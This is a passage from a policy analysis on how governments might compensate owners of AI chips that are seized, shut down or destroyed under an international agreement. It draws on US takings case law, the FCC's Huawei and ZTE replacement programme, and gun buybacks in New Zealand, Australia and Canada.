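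Chief Judge Jones, dissenting in part in *Cors v. United States*, would have deducted $1,500 for the effect of the government's requisitions on the tug's price. The government had requisitioned 16 tugs during the seven months in which the owner held the MacArthur. Jones thought it as unreasonable to ignore their effect as to attribute the entire price increase to the government. Courts regularly estimate damages for pain and suffering without an exact measure, and he saw no reason to refuse an estimate here. The rule excluding price increases caused by the government remained law, but it did not reduce what the government had to pay for the MacArthur.

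### Splitting a rise in chip prices

A government that gathered chips would eventually take far more than 5% of them, and its demand could affect the price well before the valuation date. Suppose the price of a used chip rises from $15,000 to $21,000 in the year before that date. During that year, private companies want 40,000 more chips than before, and the government buys 10,000 to fill its first monitored sites. If each additional chip raises the price by the same 12 cents, private demand accounts for $4,800 of the increase and government demand for $1,200. The owner receives $19,800, which includes the increase from private demand but not the increase from government demand.

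Prices seldom rise so evenly with demand. When supply is tight, the last few buyers can push up the price much more than the first. Suppose instead that the price is P = 15,000 + 2.4q², where q is the additional demand in thousands of chips. With all 50,000 chips of additional demand, the price is again $21,000. Without the government's 10,000, it would have been $18,840, so the government seems to have added $2,160. But if the government had been the only new buyer, it would have raised the price by only $240. Each buyer's effect depends on how much the other is buying, so there is no single correct way to divide the increase.

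The majority in Cors wanted to remove the price increase that the government's need had created. The natural way to do that is to estimate what the chip would have sold for without that need, which gives the owner $18,840. A judge who found the formula too conjectural might follow Whitaker and award the full $21,000. Chip valuers would have rental indexes and records of far more than six sales, but they would still have to infer what the price would have been without the government's need.

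The judge would also have to decide what counts as government demand. If a defence ministry rents more cloud computing, cloud companies may buy more chips to serve it. Whitaker's view of the harbour boom suggests that owners could keep the resulting increase in value. The same court was less certain in 1953, when it valued a freighter called the International. In *Smith-Douglass Co. v. United States*, Judge Madden wrote that the government's shipments to allies and its imports for stockpiles might justify a deduction, although the amounts were too small to matter.

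The deduction also depends on how the market is defined. Cors covers ships that "perform the same or related functions", so large government purchases of B200s could justify a deduction from the price of an H100. Purchases of office computers probably couldn't, even if they needed the same scarce memory as the H100.

Chip owners would probably keep most of the premiums they have enjoyed so far after these deductions. When used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, buyers were paying to avoid a wait for new ones, not competing with a government for chips. But if traders heard that the government planned to buy old V100s and bid them up from $60 to $300, the government could deduct the extra $240, because it would come from speculation on compensation for a likely taking.

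A shortage also makes orders for new chips more valuable. In August 1917 the government requisitioned the unfinished hull of a ship for which a company had paid $419,500 of the $831,630 price. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the company's rights under the building contract. Chip buyers could make the same argument. If a company has paid half of the $30,000 it agreed to pay for a chip, and could now sell the chip for $36,000, its order is worth $21,000, because it still owes $15,000. Returning its $15,000 deposit would leave it $6,000 short, before any deduction for government demand.

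### When the government lowers the price first

Governments can also push prices down before they take something. From 1933, Commodities Trading Corporation built up a large stock of black pepper to sell when prices rose. In December 1941 the government capped the price. In May 1944 the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of the firm's pepper and offered the ceiling price of 6.63 cents a pound, or about $50,000. The firm claimed 22 cents a pound, or about $167,000.

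Whitaker (1949), in *Commodities Trading Corporation v. United States*, awarded 15 cents a pound, or about $114,000. He took into account what the Court of Claims called "retention value", the amount the firm could have gained by holding the pepper until price controls ended, which is very close to option value. As the firm had expected, the price rose once controls ended in 1946, and pepper sold for 50 to 60 cents a pound and more.

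In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), a U.S. Supreme Court majority reduced the award to the ceiling price. Justice Hugo Black noted that the law required ceilings to be generally fair and that most owners could not legally sell for more. To calculate retention value, the value of holding the goods until controls ended, a court would have had to guess, as of 1944, when the war would end, when Congress would lift the controls and how far prices would then rise. Paying it would also have favored firms that could afford to withhold essential goods over those that had sold at the legal price.

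The firm also pointed out that the pepper had cost it 12.7 cents a pound, including storage. Black considered this irrelevant, because market value is the same whether the owner paid more or less than the current price. The government suspected the firm of handing over its most expensive bags on purpose. Chip owners would be tempted to do the same under any scheme that paid them what each chip had cost and let them choose which to surrender. Black did allow an owner to ask for more than the ceiling price by proving unusual hardship.

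Under this ruling, an AI company that kept idle chips for a later expansion could not claim a separate sum for the right to wait. But Black accepted that the current market price may already be higher because buyers expect prices to rise. The company would receive whatever buyers would pay for that chance, even if it expected a much larger rise itself.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed that retention value was a mistake but objected to using the ceiling as the only measure. The price-control law had provided that nobody had to sell. Jackson complained that the government could now set a price for voluntary sales and then force owners to sell at that price. Frankfurter, dissenting in part, would have considered the pepper's cost if a fair calculation put it above the ceiling. Jackson also observed that a world market with much higher prices still existed. Chips might have no such market for comparison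 if the agreement covered every major country.

The owner of the International lost money because the government lowered ship prices, though it set no official ceiling on them. Freighters like it had sold for about $20 per ton of carrying capacity in 1939 and about $90 in June 1941. In July 1941 Congress let the Maritime Commission control routes, cargoes and rates, and by April 1942 the price had dropped to $60. The commission's chairman later told Congress that the commission had deliberately delayed requisitioning ships until their values fell. Madden knew this and still based the award on the lower price, about $290,000 for the ship and its equipment. That was nearly four times what the ship had been worth in 1939, so the owner kept most of the wartime gain.

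A chip agreement could unintentionally have the same effect. If limits on training runs took effect before the surrender and used H100s lost a third of their price, as freighters did, an $18,500 chip would be worth only about $12,300 when surrendered. The owner could argue that the limits were part of the taking. In Pung, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that market value ignores changes caused by the taking itself, and applied this to a house that sold cheaply because of a foreclosure. The government could reply that limits on training are a separate regulation, like the shipping controls. That reply would be more convincing if the limits had existed for years than if one agreement imposed both the limits and the surrender.

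### Renting a laundry by force

Two weeks after *Cors*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), which dealt with property the government intended to give back. In November 1942 the Army took over a family-owned laundry in Omaha to wash clothes for its personnel. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the owners as manager. It renewed its occupation every year and returned the plant in March 1946. The company had no other laundry, so it stopped serving its regular customers. A jury awarded the company $70,000 a year in rent, or $252,000 in total, plus $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear.

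The company argued that it should receive the difference between the property's market value when the Army arrived and its value when the Army left. The Court thought the best guide was the rent a tenant would have agreed to pay, because everyone had known from the start that the occupation was temporary. Under the company's method, an owner could lose the use of a building for years and receive nothing if its market value did not fall.

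When the government takes a building for a short time, it may owe more than ordinary rent. In the General Motors case, the government had taken a warehouse for a year from a company that rented it on a long lease. The jury awarded $38,597.86, based on the ordinary rent for an empty building. The company said it had spent more than $46,000 on moving its stock and lost more than $31,000 in fixtures, and it still owed its landlord about $40,000 for the year. Roberts ruled that the jury should have considered what a tenant would charge to clear out its goods and let someone else use the space briefly. That price would reflect the moving costs. The government had to pay separately for the fixtures.

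The laundry also lost its customers. It described this as losing its "trade routes", meaning both its customer lists and the likelihood that the people on them would keep coming back. Courts normally ignore this kind of loss. When the government buys a shop's premises outright, the owner can reopen on another street and keep many of its customers, so the government has not taken them. But if a city takes over a private water company and continues to run it, the former owner can't realistically compete, and the city must pay for the business as well as the pipes.

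Frankfurter, this time writing for the majority, thought the laundry was more like the water company. Its owners could not sensibly open a second laundry when the Army might return the first within a year. They also had no realistic way to sell or rent out their customers for such an uncertain period, so they could only wait. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government had to pay for the temporary use of the trade routes if the company could prove that the routes had any value to a buyer.

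The Court left the amount to the trial court but suggested what evidence to look for. Unusually high profits relative to the value of the plant might show that the laundry's customers had a value of their own. The laundry had earned an average of $39,375 a year, which was about 6% of its own valuation of the plant but about 9% of the government's lower valuations. The company's higher valuation therefore made its profits look less unusual, which weakened its claim for the value of its customers. Spending on winning new customers might also help to show their value. The Court wanted solid evidence because a list of customers may have no value, while a building almost certainly has some.

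Douglas, who had written the Cors opinion, dissented with three others. He thought the Army was paying for something it did not get, because it wanted a laundry for its own personnel and had no use for the civilian customers. That argument seems hard to reconcile with a rule that measures the owner's loss. His other objection is harder to answer. If the Army had kept the laundry permanently, the company would have lost all its customers and received nothing for them, so Douglas could not see why a smaller, temporary loss deserved payment.

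The majority answered that an owner who loses a building permanently can usually move, while one who expects to get it back cannot. Yet Frankfurter admitted that the Court had once refused to pay even when the owner had no other place to move to. Courts still rely on the decision in cases about temporary takings. OpenJurist's record of the 1949 ruling lists 956 later decisions that cite it, and none that treats it negatively.

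### Pricing a chip that must stay off

Like the laundry, an owner whose chips must stay off until inspectors can verify their use keeps title, expects to regain the use of its property and may be unable to buy a substitute. The main difference is that the government isn't using the chips itself. Roberts wrote that government action can amount to a taking without occupation if it deprives the owner of all or most of their interest in the property. A complete shutdown for several years could meet that description, but a ban on large training runs is much less likely to if the owner can still rent out the chips for other work.

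Take the H100 from the previous section, which should earn about $11,000 after costs in its first remaining year and $5,900 in each of the next two. A two-year shutdown would cost the owner about $14,900 in today's money. The laundry company's method gives a similar figure, $13,900, because the chip is worth $19,300 at the start and about $5,400 when it comes back. The figures are close because two years use up most of the chip's remaining life. But if a shortage raised the chip's value on its return to $16,000, the owner would receive only $3,300 under that method, despite losing at least as much rent as without the shortage.

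Fair compensation depends on the length of the rental, as it did for the warehouse. If the government renewed a shutdown each year but paid the lower hourly rate of a three-year contract, it would underpay the owner of a fully rented H100 by about $4,300 in the first year, based on the rental figures in the previous section. The owner might recover this later if rents fell as expected, but not if the shutdown ended after twelve months.

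To claim for lost customers, a cloud company would need to show that its customers had value beyond that of the chips. Suppose its hardware is worth $100 million and a normal return is 10%, but it earns $16 million a year because its customers are loyal. The Court's suggested method attributes the extra $6 million a year to those customers. Over a two-year shutdown, that has a present value of about $10.4 million, on top of the rent. If the high earnings were instead due to a shortage of chips, the market rent would already include them, and the company would be claiming the same money twice.

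The claim would also depend on whether other providers had to switch off. The laundry's customers could take their washing elsewhere. If approved data centres kept running while one company's chips were off, its customers would probably move and might not return. If every provider had to stop, many customers might come back once service resumed.

Governments might instead take over clusters and run them, as the United States did with a coal mine in 1943 to avert a strike. The mine's owner sought compensation for the entire operating loss while the government ran the mine, but the Court of Claims allowed only the part that came from wage increases ordered by a government board. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that award in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co., Inc.* (1951). By analogy, a chip owner might recover costs that came from the government's orders, but would have more difficulty recovering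 losses the cluster would have made anyway.

Douglas's objection would matter greatly for chips because they age so quickly. If the government bought the example H100, the owner would get about $18,500 and nothing for lost customers, even if the agreement prevented the owner from buying other chips and starting again. If the government let the owner keep title but kept the chip off for its last three years, the rent alone would come to $19,300, and the owner could also try to claim for lost customers. A court might decide that a shutdown lasting for the rest of a chip's useful life is permanent, whatever the government calls it, and award only the market price.

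## Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment: paying replacement cost

The Constitution requires the government to pay at least market value, but Congress can pay more. It did so for small American phone and internet companies that had built their networks with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers. The US government considers this equipment a threat to national security. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reimburses these companies for removing, destroying and replacing the equipment, in a programme known as "rip and replace".

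Compensation at market value would have paid the companies the price of used equipment from suppliers the government had just declared dangerous. They could not have replaced it with similar second-hand equipment, which would have come from the same suppliers. To keep their customers connected, they had to buy from another manufacturer, usually at the price of new equipment.

### What the FCC pays for

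According to the FCC's guide for carriers, *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2026), a company could apply for reimbursement if it provided broadband, had ten million or fewer customers and had obtained its Huawei or ZTE equipment by 30 June 2020. Schools, libraries and health care providers with their own networks could qualify too. Because of the cutoff date, nobody could buy banned equipment later and charge the government for replacing it. The only application window so far ran from October 2021 to January 2022.

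Carriers that receive federal subsidies for phone and internet service had to remove the equipment, while other carriers had to do so only if they joined the programme. The FCC (2021) also amended its rules to cover equipment that carriers had bought but never installed, because it wanted to get rid of all of it. A chip scheme would need a similar rule for uninstalled chips.

The FCC pays for a replacement comparable to what the carrier removed. Manufacturers no longer sell equivalents of some older equipment, so the FCC interprets "comparable" with some flexibility. For example, a carrier with an old mobile network can install 4G equipment that is ready for 5G. The FCC bases the payment on the invoice for the new equipment, so a carrier with ten-year-old radios gets new ones without a deduction for age.

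Carriers must pay for any further upgrade themselves. Suppose a carrier removes a microwave link that it could replace for $30,000, but prefers a fibre connection costing $50,000. The FCC would pay up to $30,000 and the carrier would pay the other $20,000. The carrier would also have to submit a supplier's quote for a replacement microwave link, so that the FCC could work out how much to cover.

Many related costs qualify if they are reasonable. The FCC may pay for temporary facilities that keep a network running, for employees' hours on the project, and for replacing other manufacturers' equipment that will not work with the new equipment. It does not pay for general overheads or for maintaining the Huawei equipment until it is replaced. A carrier also cannot claim revenue it lost during the changeover, because the FCC reimburses only costs the carrier can document.

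### A catalogue of prices

To apply, each carrier had to estimate its costs. The FCC hired a consultancy, Widelity, to interview people in the industry confidentially and compile a price list. The FCC's *Final Catalog of Eligible Expenses and Estimated Costs* (2021) gives a low, a high and an average price for items ranging from customers' modems to helicopter lifts. It lists a baseband unit, which processes signals at a mobile phone mast, at $7,461 to $54,773, with an average of $31,117. Carriers could use the average without further evidence or submit their own estimate with a supplier's quote.

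These averages are the midpoints of the ranges, not averages of what carriers had paid. When a range is wide, the midpoint can be far from the actual price. The catalogue lists switches for a small business or campus network at $2,195 to $239,270, so a carrier that needed one of the cheapest could enter an estimate of more than $120,000.

A carrier's estimate set its allocation, the most it could draw. The FCC then checked each invoice, so a high estimate did not guarantee a high payment. Its reviewers asked whether carriers typically incurred the cost invoiced, how it compared with the alternatives, and whether the new equipment did much more than the old. But a high estimate helped a carrier while the programme was short of money. Suppose two carriers would each end up spending $10 million, and one estimated $10 million and the other $15 million. If the FCC could fund 40% of every estimate,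 the first could draw $4 million and the second $6 million.

A catalogue for AI chips would be easier to compile, because a few models make up most of the stock and several firms already track their prices. It should use actual sale prices and give each model its own narrow category.

### Proof that the old equipment is gone

Carriers must make the old equipment permanently inoperable and may not transfer it in working order to anyone, including foreign networks. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Best Practices for Equipment Disposal* (2021) recommends that carriers wipe, physically destroy and then recycle equipment that stores data. They can skip the wiping for equipment that processes data without storing any. Equipment that does neither, such as a mounting bracket, can go straight to recycling once nobody can reconnect it. AI chips would need physical destruction under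 this approach.

The FCC advises carriers to keep shipping records, photographs or video, a dated inventory of everything they remove, and a certificate from the company that destroyed the equipment. They must keep their records for ten years after the last payment. A carrier that breaks the rules and fails to correct the problem must repay everything it received. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications Services for refusing to let inspectors into two premises.

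This system ties payment to a verified result, which a chip agreement would also need. But it relies heavily on paperwork from carriers and their contractors. A dishonest owner could profit much more from hiding a cluster of AI chips than from keeping an old Huawei radio, so inspectors would probably want to compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records and watch the destruction themselves.

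### $1.9 billion for $4.98 billion of work

The FCC asked carriers in 2019 what removal would cost, and their answers came to $1.837 billion. Congress appropriated $1.9 billion. The FCC later approved estimates of $4.98 billion from companies that applied for reimbursement, 2.7 times the survey's total. One likely reason is that many companies that could later apply had not taken part in the survey. It was voluntary for carriers without federal subsidies, and the cable company Mediacom told the FCC that many smaller providers had lacked the resources to assess their whole networks for it.

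Congress had given priority to companies with two million or fewer customers, but there was too little money even for them, so the FCC gave each one about 39.5% of its approved costs. In 2021 the Rural Wireless Association, a trade group, had warned that a cut of 20% to 30% would drive small rural companies out of business. The actual cut was about 60%, and it lasted from mid-2022 until April 2025. The example H100, with three years of life left, would have been almost worthless by the time its owner was paid in full.

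In December 2024 Congress authorised the FCC to borrow another $3.08 billion. This raised the smaller companies' funding to 100% of their original estimates. Level 3 Communications, which was outside the priority group and had received nothing, got the rest, which covered 29.79% of its estimate. The FCC (2026) announced on 4 September that it had repaid the loan, partly with proceeds from a June auction of radio spectrum that drew $3.572 billion in winning bids.

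Replacing the equipment has been slow. By 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, or 30% of the cost estimates it had approved. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), companies had certified the work complete for 53 of the 126 applications in the priority group, although most had faced a deadline of 8 May. Many of the others received extensions, and Level 3 has until May 2027. About 35% of the companies that filed a recent progress update reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. They mentioned long waits, competition from other buyers and prices that had risen since they applied.

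The FCC does not increase an allocation when prices rise, so the companies bear that risk. If a chip scheme did the same, an owner whose allocation assumed a $30,000 H100 would have to pay another $6,000 if the price reached $36,000. A large scheme could itself raise prices, because thousands of owners would be buying replacements at once.

### Three summer camps and a landfill

Courts have refused to make replacement cost the constitutional rule for compensation. *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979) concerned three summer camps that a Lutheran organisation ran along the Delaware River. The government wanted the land for public recreation and offered $485,400. The organisation asked for about $5.8 million to build equivalent camps elsewhere, which would have to meet regulations that did not apply to the old ones. A jury put the market value at $740,000, and the U.S. Supreme Court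 held that this was enough.

Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that the organisation had no duty to build new camps. If it took the $5.8 million and never built them, or built and then sold them, it would get a windfall. He accepted that market value might leave the organisation unable to continue, but the same happens to families who lose an old house and cannot afford a new one. Compensation does not cover the extra value that an owner's special need gives a property, if another buyer would not pay for it. The organisation also could not claim for what the public lost when the camps closed.

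If a company's data centre has a power connection or planning permission that the company could not get today, then under Marshall's reasoning it could recover what a buyer would pay for those advantages, but not the full cost of recreating them at a new site.

In December 1984 the Court applied the same rule to a public owner that was assumed to have a duty to replace what it lost. *United States v. 50 Acres of Land* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1985) concerned a landfill in Duncanville, Texas, that the federal government took for a flood control project. The city still had to dispose of its rubbish, so it bought a larger site and spent more than $1,276,000 on it. A jury found that a reasonable substitute would cost $723,624.01, but the city received only the old landfill's market value, which the jury put at $225,000.

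Justice John Paul Stevens thought paying for a substitute could give the city a windfall even if the city built it, because the new landfill was better. It could hold 2.1 million cubic yards of waste, while the old one had room for only 650,000 more. An appeals court had wanted to award replacement cost minus a deduction for this improvement. Stevens objected that the deduction would be complicated to calculate and, if done correctly, might just produce the market value.

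The figures from the trial support him. Multiplying the jury's $723,624 by 650,000/2,100,000 gives about $224,000 for the capacity the city lost. Adjusting instead for how long each landfill was due to last (12.8 years for the old one and 41.6 for the new one) gives about $222,700. Both are within about 1% of the jury's market value. The example H100's depreciated replacement cost of $15,000 to $17,600 was also not far from its market value of $18,500.

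Stevens also worried about overspending, because an owner has little reason to economise when someone else will pay for the replacement. Duncanville had paid the seller's asking price without bargaining or getting an appraisal, and the government's experts thought it had paid too much. The FCC's catalogue, its rule on comparable equipment and its invoice checks address this problem, but they require a staff of reviewers, and the programme had received 57,743 claims by the end of May 2026.

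### When a court might pay more

The Court lets judges use another measure when market value is too hard to determine, or when paying it would be manifestly unjust to the owner or the public. Marshall gave roads and sewers as examples of property that people sell too rarely to have a reliable price, but people trade chips constantly. If an agreement banned private sales, a court could probably start from the last prices before the ban.

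Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Justice Lewis Powell, thought paying only market value would be manifestly unjust if a local government proved that the payment fell well short of covering its loss and that the government needed a substitute to keep an essential service going. A city whose emergency call centre depended on its own AI cluster might meet that test. A private hospital would find it harder to do so, because O'Connor wrote only about local governments.

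A cloud company might argue that its contracts oblige it to replace the chips. Justice Byron White anticipated and rejected this argument in the summer camps case. He noted that private companies can also have a contractual duty to replace what they lose, but he did not see why that duty should raise the price of the lost property. The new facility would be worth more and last longer than the old one, no matter who required the owner to build it.

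Stevens noted that Congress can still authorise more than the constitutional minimum, and gave its relocation payments as an example. Governments can therefore choose to pay replacement cost, and their main reason would be to get owners to cooperate. A carrier that knows the FCC will pay for a working network has less reason to delay removal or conceal equipment than one that expects the scrap price.

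### When the agreement forbids the replacement

The FCC could pay for replacements because the danger came from the supplier, and radios from another manufacturer provide the same phone service without the security risk. With AI chips, the danger lies in what the chips can do. If a government removes 10,000 H100s from a private data centre and pays for 10,000 equivalent chips, the danger remains unless the new chips are under inspection.

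The FCC pays when a company buys something. If an agreement forbade owners to replace their chips, they would have no invoice for a replacement, so a strict copy of the FCC's programme would pay for removal and destruction but nothing for the lost chips. A scheme could instead pay the replacement cost as a lump sum, regardless of what the owner does next. The owner would then get the price of a new chip for a three-year-old one, which is the windfall that worried Marshall.

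| Rule | Payment for the example H100 |
|---|---|
| Reimbursement, and the owner buys a new H100 | $30,000 |
| Reimbursement, with funds for only 39.5% of costs | $11,850 |
| Reimbursement, and the owner may not buy a replacement | $0 |
| Lump sum for a new H100 | $30,000 |
| Lump sum, depreciated | $15,000 |
| Fair market value | $18,500 |

Replacement cost works well for a university that uses its cluster for lawful research and only has to move it to a monitored site. The university would mainly pay for transport, installation and temporary computing, and the FCC already reimburses similar expenses. The method works badly for a company that bought chips to train a model larger than the agreement allows. No purchase could restore that project, so the company would have to base its claim on market value or lost income.

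### Paying with computing instead of money

A government could also provide the replacement itself. When a new reservoir on the Snake River would flood three quarters of American Falls, Idaho, the federal government moved most of the town across the river. In *Brown v. United States* (1923), Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that "compensation by substitution" seemed the best way to make the townspeople whole. Stevens later read the case to mean that the government could have given Duncanville a new landfill instead of money, but did not have to.

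*Brown* does not settle whether an owner must accept an unwanted substitute. The owners in that case held land where the government planned to rebuild the town, and they challenged its power to take that land at all. Elsewhere, the Court has described just compensation as market value "paid in money". A chip scheme would be legally safer if owners could choose between a substitute and cash.

For many small owners, the obvious substitute is remote access to chips in an approved data centre. Suppose the government gives the owner of the example H100 as many hours of access as it would have used, which is 80% of the time for three years. At the contract rents assumed earlier, that access is worth about $32,900 in today's money. This is far more than the chip's $19,300 income value, because the rent also covers electricity, maintenance and the building. An owner who can rent out its old hall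 saves about $13,700 of those costs over the three years. The government could charge the owner that amount for the access, and the owner would still have a net benefit of about $19,300.

Access is a fair substitute only if the owner can do the same lawful work with it. A hospital may need assurance that nobody else can read its patients' data, and a laboratory may need all its chips at once. The government would have to guarantee the computing hours for the rest of the old chip's life and pay cash if it later withdrew them. A cloud company would also need permission to resell its hours, since it bought the chips to serve customers. Other owners would also benefit from being able to sell hours they no longer needed.

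A government could also replace surrendered chips with permitted hardware, such as chips that run finished models as fast as an H100 but have slow connections between them, which makes them poorly suited to large training runs. A business that only uses a small model to answer customers' questions would lose little from the exchange, but a company that trained models within the agreement's limits could lose much more and would need cash for the difference in value.

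Payment in kind also reduces the risk of a bidding war for replacements, provided the government already has the capacity. If it moves the existing chips into monitored sites and destroys none, it can give owners access to the same machines. If it destroys them, it has to buy or build substitute capacity first, and owners would face delays like those the carriers have had.

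## Gun buybacks: fixed price lists for goods to be destroyed

A government that bans a type of gun can't follow the FCC in paying owners for replacements, because owners may not lawfully buy another. In 2019 New Zealand instead published a price list and paid licensed owners those prices for banned guns they handed in for destruction. Parliament had banned most semi-automatic guns four weeks after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch on 15 March. Owners had from 20 June to 20 December to surrender them.

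### How New Zealand set its prices

The police hired the consultancy KPMG to price more than 300 types of gun. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), KPMG spoke to retailers, importers, collectors and auctioneers, and checked sales on the website TradeMe. The *Arms (Prohibited Firearms, Magazines, and Parts) Amendment Regulations 2019* defined each model's base price as its value immediately before 10 March 2019. That date was five days before the attack, so neither panic buying nor the ban could affect the price. The police also considered whether the manufacturer still sold, had replaced or had discontinued the model.

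The final version of New Zealand Police's *Prohibited Firearms and Parts Buy-Back Price List* (2019) gives semi-automatic rifles base prices from NZ$750 to NZ$10,000. The base price of an AR-15, a type of rifle which many companies make, varies by brand from NZ$1,500 for the cheapest to NZ$9,000 for the most expensive. Owners received a percentage of the base price that depended on the gun's condition.

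| Condition | Description | Share of base price | Rifle with a base price of NZ$3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or near-new | Hard to tell whether anyone has used it | 95% | NZ$2,850 |
| Used | Safe and working, with superficial wear | 70% | NZ$2,100 |
| Poor | Unsafe or not working | 25% | NZ$750 |

Assessors rated 58% of the guns near-new and 2% poor. If cheap and expensive guns were in similar condition, owners received about 84% of the base price on average. The regulations limited payment to the gun itself and excluded business interruption, other economic losses and sentimental value, much as American courts do when they award market value.

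The first list had 314 guns and the last had 454. The Council of Licensed Firearms Owners, a lobby group, complained in Scoop's *More than 350 banned firearms* that the government had underestimated the number and value of the guns it was banning. It pointed out that the 40 models added in July and August had average base prices of NZ$4,600 to NZ$4,800. The police raised 98 payments after the owners had handed in their guns, because a later list added the model or increased its price. They raised another 175 after reassessing individual guns.

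### Parts, dealers' stock and unusual guns

The police also bought magazines, silencers and other parts, at 70% of their base price if they worked and 25% if they didn't. The police paid only for parts that could not fit a lawful gun.

A list that prices both whole guns and parts can encourage owners to take guns apart. KPMG considered this risk, but the final list did not entirely remove it. An owner with one of the cheapest AR-15s in used condition would get NZ$1,050 for the whole rifle. The same rifle in three pieces would bring NZ$1,390 (NZ$375 for the lower section, NZ$700 for the upper section and barrel, and NZ$315 for the bolt assembly). The owner of a NZ$3,000 model would get more by leaving it whole. In November 2019 the government let the police pay less than the full price for parts beyond what an owner would reasonably need for personal use. The owners' council criticised this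 change in Scoop's *Police Trash Basic Rule of Law Principle* (2019).

Dealers received what they had paid for their stock, plus freight, but no profit margin. They first had to try to cancel orders or return guns to suppliers, and the government covered the shortfall if a supplier gave only a partial refund. A dealer could earn more by presenting stock as a personal gun, because the price for those was closer to retail. The police meant to keep dealers from using the public collection events, but their controls failed at first, and about 20% of dealers handed in personal items there. In February 2020, two months after the scheme closed, the police were still processing 144 of 517 dealer claims.

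Owners could apply for an individual valuation if their gun was rare, or if they had modified a listed gun so that it was worth at least 30% more than its base price. Applicants paid a non-refundable fee of NZ$138, and a panel that included valuation, insurance and firearms experts advised on the price.

An owner who disagreed with an assessor could ask for a second assessor, then take the dispute to the officer in charge of the event, and then to the police's national operations centre. The police kept the gun intact during the dispute. If it was still unresolved, the owner could go to a District Court judge, who could not award more than actual market value under the *Arms Act 1983*. The Office of the Auditor-General found that the police should have explained the steps before court more clearly to owners. The police received only 18 formal complaints from more than 36,000 transactions,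 although some unhappy owners may not have known they could dispute an assessment.

### What New Zealand paid

| | Budget or first estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | NZ$150 million | About NZ$120 million, forecast in February 2020 |
| Administration | NZ$18 million | Up to NZ$35 million |
| Guns collected | Between 55,000 and 240,000 in existence | 60,297 |
| Guns modified to make them lawful | No estimate | 5,630 |

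The final gun counts come from a police statement in The Lawyer Mag, which also reports 299,837 parts and magazines. The police had paid NZ$102 million by the day the scheme closed, nine months after the attack. By comparison, small American carriers waited almost three years for full funding to replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment.

Administration cost about 29 cents for every dollar of compensation, or roughly NZ$530 per gun collected or modified. That excludes the time of ordinary officers who helped at events. The police had estimated administration costs before they knew the price of their own computer system, by adjusting the cost of a 1990s Australian buyback for population, inflation and exchange rates. Spending the same amount per chip would add less than 3% to the $18,500 price of a used H100, so a chip scheme could afford much more careful inspections.

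### Australia's flat rates and Canada's long wait

Australia's earlier buyback, which followed a mass shooting at Port Arthur in 1996, also set prices for individual models. New Zealand's police brought in two Australians to help design their scheme. The NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW* says the 1996 programme removed more than 700,000 guns.

After the attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025, Australia announced a new national buyback with much simpler prices. New South Wales began accepting guns on 2 November 2026. It pays the same amount for every gun of a given type, regardless of brand or condition.

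| Type of gun | Payment |
|---|---|
| Revolver | A$1,000 |
| Semi-automatic handgun | A$850 |
| Double-barrelled shotgun | A$850 |
| Single-barrelled shotgun | A$650 |
| Rimfire rifle | A$600 |
| Centrefire rifle | A$1,000 |
| Air rifle | A$450 |

From early 2027, owners will be able to pay for a valuation of any gun worth A$3,000 or more and receive up to A$10,000. The owner of a centrefire rifle worth A$2,900 will get A$1,000, while the owner of one worth A$3,000 can get nearly A$3,000 after the fee. Helen Dalton objects in *Pay People What the Gun Is Actually Worth* that the rates ignore both a gun's value and the cost of replacing it. The state's opposition leader also wants payments to reflect fair market value, according to The Daily Aus' *NSW becomes first state to roll out gun buyback scheme*.

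Flat rates may also affect which guns the state gets. The new law limits most licence holders to four or ten guns, so owners with more than that can choose which to give up. They will probably surrender an old rifle worth A$300 for A$1,000 and keep the valuable ones. A chip scheme that let owners keep a small number of chips would have the same problem if it paid one price per H100-equivalent.

In the first month, owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together that is about 4% of the 274,000 guns that New South Wales expects the reforms to affect (*NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*). It is too early to attribute the low share to the prices, because the new ownership limits are not yet in force and the state has told owners who want a valuation to wait. Only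 one other government, the Australian Capital Territory, has joined the national scheme.

Canada has banned about 2,500 types of firearm since May 2020. In March 2026 its Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the first bans, and the government later extended its amnesty for owners until 90 days after the ruling (Bronskill 2026, *CP NewsAlert*). Owners had declared 51,000 guns for compensation by late March, according to *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (Wilson 2026), which a gun owners' group published to urge people to leave the program. That was 33% to 38% of the government's target, which Wilson says had moved between 136,000 and 155,000. Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) reports that owners had surrendered 41% by October. The government has listed C$58.4 million in payments to individuals without saying what period they cover, according to Rebel News' *Public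 Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*.

The court case gives Canadian owners a reason to wait that has little to do with the price list. Suppose a rifle is worth C$2,000 to its owner if the court overturns the ban, and the government offers C$1,500. If the government will still pay after the ruling, the owner loses nothing by waiting. If payments end before the ruling, waiting makes sense only if the owner thinks the court is more than 75% likely to overturn the ban. In October the responsible minister said the buyback was nearing its end. *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* (Dhaliwal, 2026) quotes a gun owners' group that fears people who waited will get nothing. Chip owners who expected an international agreement to collapse would face the same choice.

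### Did higher prices bring in more guns?

New Zealand's police set their prices partly to encourage owners to take part, and the NZ Herald warned that low prices could discourage them. Neither had direct evidence of how much price affects participation. The best test would be to offer similar owners different prices, which none of these schemes did.

In a survey of 438 people at New Zealand's collection events, 78% thought their compensation was fair. But the survey missed any owners who stayed home because the price was too low.

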